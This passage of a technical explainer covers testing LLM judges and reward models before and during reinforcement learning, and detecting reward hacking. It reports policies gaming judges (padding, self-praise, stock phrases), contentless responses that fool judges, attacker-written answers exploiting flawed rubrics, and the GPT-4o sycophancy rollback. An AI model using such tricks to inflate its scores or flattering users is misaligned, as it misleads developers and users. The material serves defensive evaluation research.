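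Wang saw no initial improvement like the one in the 2022 curves. No combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Accuracy on the training samples rose early, but in the four combinations that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy's random samples had moved closer to the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability. When the reward was based on correct answers, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points. The smaller one showed no clear gain even then, so the judges can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

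One of the accepted answers shows why these errors are hard to catch. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures and wrote out the sum, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1. Every line before the last is correct, so a reader who skims the solution could easily accept it too.

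### Flattery in a released model

A related failure reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. The company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, as some judge models do. OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of any single change, and the new signal came from people instead of a judge model. Even so, training amplified a bias in the signal, as it can when the signal comes from a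 judge model.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The live comparison was a weak safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it relied on users' immediate reactions, so it was likely to share that signal's bias.

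## Testing an evaluator before training

A developer can find many of an evaluator's mistakes before a policy learns to exploit them. Some tests use ordinary answers with trusted labels, and others use inputs chosen to provoke a particular error. A developer needs both because standard tests can miss a specific fault, as happened with an OpenAI update that made its model flatter users.

### A labelled sample from the policy

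The basic test is to sample the policy's answers to the training prompts, have people mark each one right or wrong, and compare their labels with the evaluator's. This gives the evaluator's false positive rate and recall on the kind of answers it will score when training starts.

Testing reward models on answers from other models can favor one that is worse at ranking the policy's own answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on preference data with different shares of the policy's own answers. A larger reward model supplied the gold labels. The model trained on none of the policy's answers ranked 76% of pairs from other models correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The model trained entirely on the policy's answers ranked 63% of pairs from other models correctly and 66% of pairs from the policy.

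In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own answers. However, their reward models differed only in how many training labels the researchers had flipped, which probably lowers accuracy by a similar amount on answers from any source. The source of the test answers matters more when evaluators differ in what they learned from.

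Raw agreement with people is a poor summary when most labels are the same. If 38 of 40 answers are acceptable, an evaluator that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the evaluator and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

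Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, provide a small example. They used a language model to decide whether answers went beyond the available evidence, and compared 40 of its verdicts with human labels. Their published figures imply this table:

| | Human label: violation | Human label: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: violation | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Model: no violation | 1 | 25 | 26 |
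| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The two sides agree on 38 of 40 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.95. By chance, both would report a violation 0.35 × 0.35 of the time and no violation 0.65 × 0.65 of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.545. Kappa is therefore 0.405 / 0.455, or 0.89. For the evaluator that accepts everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Kappa counts false positives and false negatives equally, so the developer still needs the false positive rate and recall. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, also depends on how often the policy is right. If an evaluator has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, its precision is about 98% when 76% of the policy's answers are correct, but only about 80% when 17% are correct. Hard prompts therefore need their own labelled sample.

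### How many labels support a low error rate

Suppose an evaluator accepts none of the wrong answers in a sample. If its true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no errors in 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. One error raises it to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

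Only wrong answers count towards the 300, so if the policy is right 76% of the time, the developer must label about 1,250 answers to find enough. Error rates measured on small samples are uncertain. In the example from Qin and colleagues, the model wrongly flagged one of 26 acceptable answers, or 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 17%.

A low average can also hide a serious flaw. A pattern that appears once in 8,000 answers would probably be missing from a sample of 300 but could turn up in the first round of a large training run. Whether training then reinforces it depends on its exposure, so the developer also has to test for patterns the sample doesn't contain.

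### Changes that should not change the verdict

Consistency tests need no labels. The developer changes something irrelevant and counts how often the verdict changes with it.

The simplest test for a judge that compares two answers is to swap their order, which reversed more than half the verdicts of some older judges. To test for length bias, the developer pads an answer with text that adds nothing. If padding makes the judge accept wrong answers it had rejected, the policy can learn to pad, whereas verdict changes in both directions mostly add noise.

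A tester can paraphrase either the answer or the judge's instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares judges under a base prompt, a short one and a long one. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 98.0%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 94.8% to 98.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 99.6% to 82.3%, mostly because it changed "true" verdicts to "false". A prompt that works well for one judge may therefore work badly for another.

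Calling a judge repeatedly with identical input measures its randomness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) called each judge five times on the same answer and criterion and counted how many of the ten possible pairs of verdicts agreed. If four verdicts are "met" and one is "not met", six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%. The paper also gave the judge strict, neutral and lenient instructions and recorded how often all three led to the same verdict.

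A rubric judge uses less computation when it marks all the criteria in one call than when it marks each one separately. In one comparison, however, marking them together lowered both accuracy and agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight settings. It also made a judge with 3 billion parameters more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the rubric. A developer who plans to mark criteria together should test the judge that way, with the criteria in more than one order.

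Good consistency does not imply good judgment. A judge that accepts every answer would pass all of these tests.

### Empty answers that must fail

Some inputs need no human label because they contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied such inputs after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had the reference answers.

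The researchers then gave a range of judges ten contentless responses to questions from five datasets. Some responses were blank or contained only punctuation, and others were generic opening phrases. The judges again had reference answers. The table compares the results with each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, where Zhao and colleagues measured it:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Contentless responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
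|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | – | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as closely as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the responses that had no content. Ordinary answers rarely look like these, so a high kappa doesn't show that a judge will reject them. Larger models did not always do better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with low acceptance rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

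The results also depended on the questions and the setup. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted less than 1% of contentless responses to questions on mixed subjects, but 28% on competition maths. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 88% to zero on school maths, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning. The developer therefore has to test the judge on the training questions, with the exact prompt and settings that training will use.

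A judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained on similar examples accepted almost none of these responses. The newest standard judges in their test date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current judges. Judges from 2026 are very accurate on ordinary answers. With the base prompt in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.8%. But the results for Qwen2.5-72B show that measuring accuracy on ordinary answers can't replace testing a judge on empty responses. A developer can do this simply by pairing each kind of empty response with a few hundred training prompts and checking that the judge accepts none of the responses.

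### Rubrics for questions with no valid answer

A rubric's criteria can reward a false claim, a flaw that even a perfect judge would not correct. ImpossibleRubrics, released in September 2026, tests for this flaw with 169 tasks. Each task has a small set of documents and a question that requires a conclusion the documents cannot support. The honest response is to explain why the question cannot be answered from the documents.

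For each task, a language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. An attacker model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores that answer and an honest one against the rubric. A verifier then checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, a list of the claims that the evidence does and does not allow. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

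One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents reported no trials of whether it prevents infection. On one criterion, the generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. The attacker's answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

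Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers. The second column of results covers 45 hard tasks, which they chose because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed on them:

| Rubric writer | Failed rubrics, 150 tasks | Failed rubrics, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
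| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |
| Reference rubrics that follow the certificate | – | 0% |

The zero in the last row shows that a rubric can resist this attacker on these tasks. Adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced failures on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the reduction for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for multiple comparisons.

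The failure rates depend heavily on the verifier. When the researchers changed only the verifier on a fixed set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The true rate is unknown, so the test is better for comparing rubrics under one verifier than for estimating how often they fail.

The outcome also varies between rubrics by the same writer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each task, and on 27 of the 45 hard tasks, some of the six failed and others held. A developer therefore learns more by testing the rubrics that training will use than by choosing a writer from the table. The attacker can read the rubric, which a policy in training usually can't, but the policy gets many more attempts.

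A rubric could pass this test by rewarding every refusal, so the benchmark also includes 48 similar-looking tasks that do have an answer. On these, a good rubric should reward giving the answer.

### A small trial of selection

The tests so far check verdicts one at a time. A best-of-n trial checks what happens when the evaluator determines which answers are selected, without training a model. The developer samples, say, 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, uses the evaluator to select one per prompt, and compares the gold labels of the selected answers with those of randomly drawn ones.

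The gold score should rise as a useful evaluator chooses from more answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two judges on medical and scientific questions. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points when a judge chose from four answers to 17.2 points when it chose from 40. A separate, larger model graded the choices, but it also used rubrics, so the trial could not detect faults the rubrics did not cover.

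If the evaluator's score rises much faster than the gold score, as in Zhou's coding experiment, the developer has a good reason not to start training.

A good result is weaker evidence, because choosing from 16 answers applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning usually does. Selection is also limited to patterns the starting policy already writes, while training can make rare patterns common.

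The developer can use the same samples to check whether the scores will give GRPO anything to learn from, by counting the pairs of answers that tie and the groups in which every answer has the same score. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the group's 28 pairs tie. GRPO can still learn from this group, but not which of the six best answers is better.

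### What evaluator benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of evaluators before a developer pays for any labels. These four measure different skills:

| Benchmark | The evaluator's task | Score without any skill | A strong published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Rank the one good answer above three bad ones | 25% in most parts | 84.1%, Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) |
| JudgeBench | Choose the objectively correct answer of two | 50% | 95.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
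| VerifyBench | Accept or reject one answer, given a reference | 50% | 95.9%, gpt-oss-120b |
| VerifyBench-Hard | The same, on answers that divided strong judges | 71% | 87.9%, gpt-oss-120b |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. Most come from unpublished conversations with real users, so evaluators are less likely to have already trained on them. The benchmark's overall score is an average, which can hide large differences between skills. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but 66.3% at checking precise instructions. One part of the benchmark uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to test whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences among them.

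The base rate matters for benchmarks too. In VerifyBench-Hard, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so an evaluator that rejected every answer would be 70.9% accurate. Yan and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.8% for Qwen3-32B, which is barely better than rejecting everything, and 62.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is worse. They found that larger models in particular tended to accept wrong answers, which is why the set contains so many.

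Scores also depend on how researchers run the judge. Yan and colleagues measured 72.6% for GPT-4o on VerifyBench-Hard, while Zhao and colleagues measured 84.3%, a gap larger than many of those between different judges. Both teams got 76.0% for the rule-based Math-Verify checker, so they probably used the same test set but gave GPT-4o different instructions.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

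Benchmarks are fairly good at identifying bad evaluators. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each of five evaluators. Judges that scored well on VerifyBench produced larger gains on maths tests, and weak ones sometimes made the policy worse. But the judges' scores ranged widely, from about 61% to 95%, so the experiment is little help in choosing between two good judges.

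Benchmarks are less reliable for choosing a reward model to use in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they chose in best-of-n selection. They then used 17 of the models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some high-scoring models did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

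*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

Wen and colleagues studied the link between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the other model's score and measured its gain in gold score as a share of the gain from optimising the gold score directly. The rank correlation between this share and the reward model's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still differ widely.

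The test was also more predictive when more answers were ranked per prompt, even for the same labelling budget. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a very good answer with a mediocre one, probably because training moves the policy towards answers near the top of the range, so telling good answers from terrible ones soon stops mattering.

Accuracy is a poor predictor partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues use "reward variance" to mean the spread of a reward model's scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that if this variance is very low, policy-gradient training is slow no matter how accurately the reward model ranks the answers. To demonstrate this, they compressed the gold scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but the policy improved more slowly with it than with less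 accurate models whose scores were further apart.

After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the comparison included the compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from very few reward models and a short run, and with longer training an inaccurate reward model is more likely to lead to reward hacking. The experiments also used RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, ties and noise are likely to matter more than the size of the spread in rewards.

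Ties may explain a similar result from Zhang and colleagues, who compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings, yet training on the ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO could learn from more groups. With a weaker judge, ratings led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons, and most of the differences were small.

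Accuracy also treats every ranking error as equally harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why this is wrong. In their simplest model, the logit of an answer $y$, which determines its probability, grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer half the time, an excellent one 5% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, and that their true scores are 0.6, 1 and 0. The average is 0.35. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.125 and the excellent one's at only 0.033, so training at first mainly reinforces mediocrity.

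If the evaluator wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05. This error helps, because the excellent answer's logit then grows at 0.048 and the mediocre one's shrinks. Other errors have almost no effect, such as a wrong score for an answer that the policy hardly ever gives, as long as that answer stays rare.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of ranking accuracy that weight harmful errors more heavily. Across several datasets and model families, these usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

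## Watching for gaming during training

Training can produce answers that no earlier test covered, so the developer has to keep checking the evaluator's scores throughout the run.

### Comparing saved checkpoints

The basic method is to have each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy at one step of training) answer the same held-out prompts, and to score the answers with both the training evaluator and a gold label. The policy is probably improving if both scores rise, and probably gaming the evaluator if the training score rises while the gold score stalls or falls. The prompts should stay the same because an easier batch could look like progress.

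A checker can supply the gold label for problems with known answers. For open-ended prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues took it from their panel of three frontier models. Panel members can share weaknesses, as the judges from three families did in Zhou's experiment, so a small set of human labels is still useful.

Frequent checks matter because gaming can spread quickly. In one run with a planted bias, the share of high-scoring answers that used the favoured phrase rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues scored answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps, and Lyu and colleagues scored 200 answers every 10 steps. Measuring the exposure of known patterns can also help in deciding when to check. Lyu and colleagues used it to predict the window of steps in which the first exploit would appear in several later runs. In all nine runs where they had named the right pattern, exploitation began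 within that window.

Small samples can detect a new exploit more easily than a stall in quality. If 5% of answers are accepted errors at the start, chance alone will rarely raise that share by 5 points in two consecutive samples of 200. But if about half of the policy's answers are right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 7 points with 200 answers and 6 points with 300. To detect a stall of 2 or 3 points, a developer needs more prompts or several answers to each.

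Answer length is an easy warning sign to check because the training logs already contain it. Lyu and colleagues' runs took 2.7 hours on average when an exploit took over and shortened the answers, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. A sharp change in either direction is a good reason to read some answers, though it doesn't prove gaming.

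### When to stop a run

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping rules in a simulation of a computing cluster that trains many models at once. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept improving. Its rule stops a run when the held-out score falls at two evaluations in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

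The rule stopped 99% of the runs that were gaming the reward and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Another rule, which stopped a run when its training loss levelled off, caught only 38% of the gaming runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones. Training loss levels off in both kinds of run, so it is a poor way to tell them apart.

More frequent evaluation saved more compute. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, while evaluating after every 15% saved 10% and after every 30% saved less than 1%. A run evaluated after every 30% has only about three evaluations, so its score has little chance to fall twice after the peak.

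These results depend on simulated scores that have a clear peak. Real scores can flatten out instead. Mahmoud and colleagues published these scores from the second half of their medical run with the weak judge:

| Step | Panel's score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.280 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 |

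With the HealthBench scores, the two-fall rule would stop the run at step 300 and keep the best checkpoint, from step 200. With the panel's scores, the small rise at step 350 resets the count, so the rule would not stop the run until step 450. In the science run with the weak judge, the panel's score never fell twice in a row, although it stopped improving after step 250. A developer can cover this case with a second rule that stops a run after several evaluations without a new best score.

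### The exploitation rate

A gap between two scores doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. For rubric training, Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compare verdicts on single criteria. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not do so at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that every member of the panel rejects:

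$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the prompt again asks how to treat a scalded hand, and the policy's answers at steps 100 and 125 receive these marks:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
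| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Says to remove rings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Explains why ice is harmful | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

The last three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 7. The whole panel rejects only the one about ice, so the exploitation rate is 2/7, or 29%. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the one about rings would count too and the rate would be 57%. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative.

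With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. So by the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's latest apparent gains were credit that no panel member would have given.

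A rise in the rate is more informative than its level. A noisy judge sometimes changes its verdict from "not met" to "met" on an answer that is no better than before, and this counts as new credit, so the rate can be well above zero without any gaming. The rate can also rise when real progress slows, because a smaller share of the new credits is then genuine. Whether the rise comes from gaming or from slower progress, continued training on that judge's score is doing less good.

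The measure takes a lot of computation because three frontier models have to mark 300 answers at each of about 19 checkpoints, or roughly 17,000 answer checks per run. It also can't detect faults in the rubric. In the strong judge's medical run, the rate stayed low even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Developers should therefore also have some judges compare checkpoints without the rubric.

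### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's own instructions and samples ten answers to each prompt. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y\mid x) - \ell(y\mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ the rubric, $y$ an answer that the policy wrote while seeing the rubric, and $\ell$ the answer's average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −1.2 per token without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. If the averages are later −0.95 and −0.80, the gap has shrunk to −0.15. A gap closer to zero means that, without seeing the rubric, the policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric.

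This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standards they were. The original model scored 0.75 in medicine with the rubric in its instructions, while the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it. The score with the rubric also stayed high during training, so a shrinking gap did not simply mean that the answers written with the rubric had got worse.

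In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. But the training score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

Three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge give a more direct test of the stopping point:

| Policy size | Panel's score peaks | Gap peaks |
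|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| 32 billion parameters | Step 400 | Step 325 |

Stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 points lower than the best checkpoint's, on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the training score's peak gave a score between 0.45 and 1.81 points lower. The gap was a good guide to the best checkpoint, but in these runs a bad choice of checkpoint lowered the panel score only slightly.

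The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The agreement between the peaks is better evidence, although it comes from single runs. Mahmoud and colleagues did rule out answer length as the explanation, because answers grew most in the runs with weak judges, where the gap stopped shrinking. Like the exploitation rate, the gap uses the rubric as the standard, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

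### Planted biases and the onset of gaming

To test a detector, researchers need to know when gaming really began, which is hard to establish when a judge has many unknown biases. Wang and colleagues addressed this in June 2026 with CHERRL, the Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. It plants one known bias in the training score:

$$R_{\text{training}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

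$R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. The clean score may itself be biased, but when two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from it by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues define onset as the first step at which two measurements both pass their thresholds. These are the average gap between the training score and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. Both are needed because the gap alone doesn't establish that the feature has become common among the answers that training rewards most. They smooth both curves and repeat the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds, such as a gap of 0.10 and a share of 20%. The onset is the most common result,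 and the range runs from the earliest result to the latest.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on medical prompts and on general instructions, with four planted biases for each. Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings:

| Prompts | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
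| Medical | A set closing phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio helps explain the differences in timing. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. It is calculated from answers in the first 60 steps, and an answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20 of 100 good answers praise themselves, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 32 of 100 poor answers do, the odds are 32 to 68, or 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

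When the ratio is near 1 or above, good answers have the feature about as often as poor ones, or more often, so training that rewards good answers doesn't suppress it and the bonus can make it spread. When the ratio is well below 1, the clean score works against the feature at first, so it starts to spread later. Within each set of prompts, runs with a lower ratio always had a later onset, but three runs per set are too few to confirm the pattern.

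How often the policy writes the feature probably matters too, as Lyu and colleagues' results on exposure would predict. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in the two settings without gaming, which rewarded polite closings on general instructions and rigid formats on medical prompts. For the set closing phrase, gaming also began earlier with larger bonuses, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

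Once gaming began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. The share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which the original model produced only 66% of the time when prompted, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Whether the damage was visible depended on the held-out test. After training on medical prompts with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues also planted the same bias in the instruction training. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark marked by a language model, the biased run scored 10.5 and the clean run 8.5, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have chosen the wrong policy. But on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow precise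 instructions, the biased run scored 23.7 and the clean run 33.3.

### Reading samples by hand

Reading only the newest high-scoring answers may reveal a strange habit, but not whether training caused it. Wang and colleagues recommend looking for a suspicious pattern in late answers, such as a repeated closing phrase, and then counting how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints. The next step is to look more closely at the checkpoints around the point where the count starts to rise.

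A good case for gaming needs samples from three periods. Early samples should contain little of the pattern, samples from the transition should show it spreading, and later samples should show that it still earns high scores. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is a common mistake. In one trial, a detection program that did this placed the onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

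Readers can agree on how strongly a feature appears if they know what to look for. Five of the researchers labelled the planted feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers, without knowing which training step each answer came from. On average, any two readers gave the same label 85% of the time, and almost all disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But they had a definition of the feature, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

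### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues also built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent to do this reading. It is a language model with tools for sampling answers, counting patterns, running short Python programs and tracking hypotheses. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores from each step, but not the clean score or any information about the planted bias.

They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models, and with a fixed monitor that read three answers at each of 16 steps. The errors here are averages over the runs in which a detector raised an alarm:

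| Detector | Runs detected | Average distance from the onset step | Average distance outside the onset range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 steps | 2 steps |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 28 steps | 3 steps |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 steps | 13 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 steps | 14 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps | 37 steps |
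| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 steps | 55 steps |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps | 57 steps |

The detection agent did better than Claude Code when both used Qwen3.5-plus, so some of its advantage comes from its search procedure. Most of the agent's remaining error came from the three-part format, where gaming emerged gradually and its onset is uncertain. Giving the fixed monitor the training scores did not help it detect gaming in more runs. The detection agent cost about five cents per run, so price is no obstacle to using it.

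All six runs contained gaming, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The agent also read each log after training had finished, when it could compare a suspicious step with everything that came later. A live monitor would have to decide with less evidence. The agent was better at identifying when gaming began than what kind of gaming it was. With Qwen3.5-397B, its estimate of when self-praise began on medical prompts was off by only one step, but it described the problem as a formatting template.

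A method that reads samples can detect an exploit only if the exploit appears in them. EleutherAI, a research group, is working on earlier indicators that use importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the samples and then corrects the estimate to account for this. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the policy on known exploits and have it write reasoning that leads towards them. They then give the start of that reasoning to the real policy and measure how often it continues to an exploit. Early in training, this method underestimates the rate of exploits by orders of magnitude, so its estimates are not reliable as actual rates.

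The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes two other kinds of detector. Evaluator Stress Tests make controlled changes to the policy's answers during training. The Cluster Separation Index flags answers whose internal representations in the reward model lie far from those of its training data. According to the survey, severe over-optimisation can occur even under a strict limit on KL divergence, so a small distance from the starting policy does not prove that a run is healthy.

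### Audits that mislead as the policy improves

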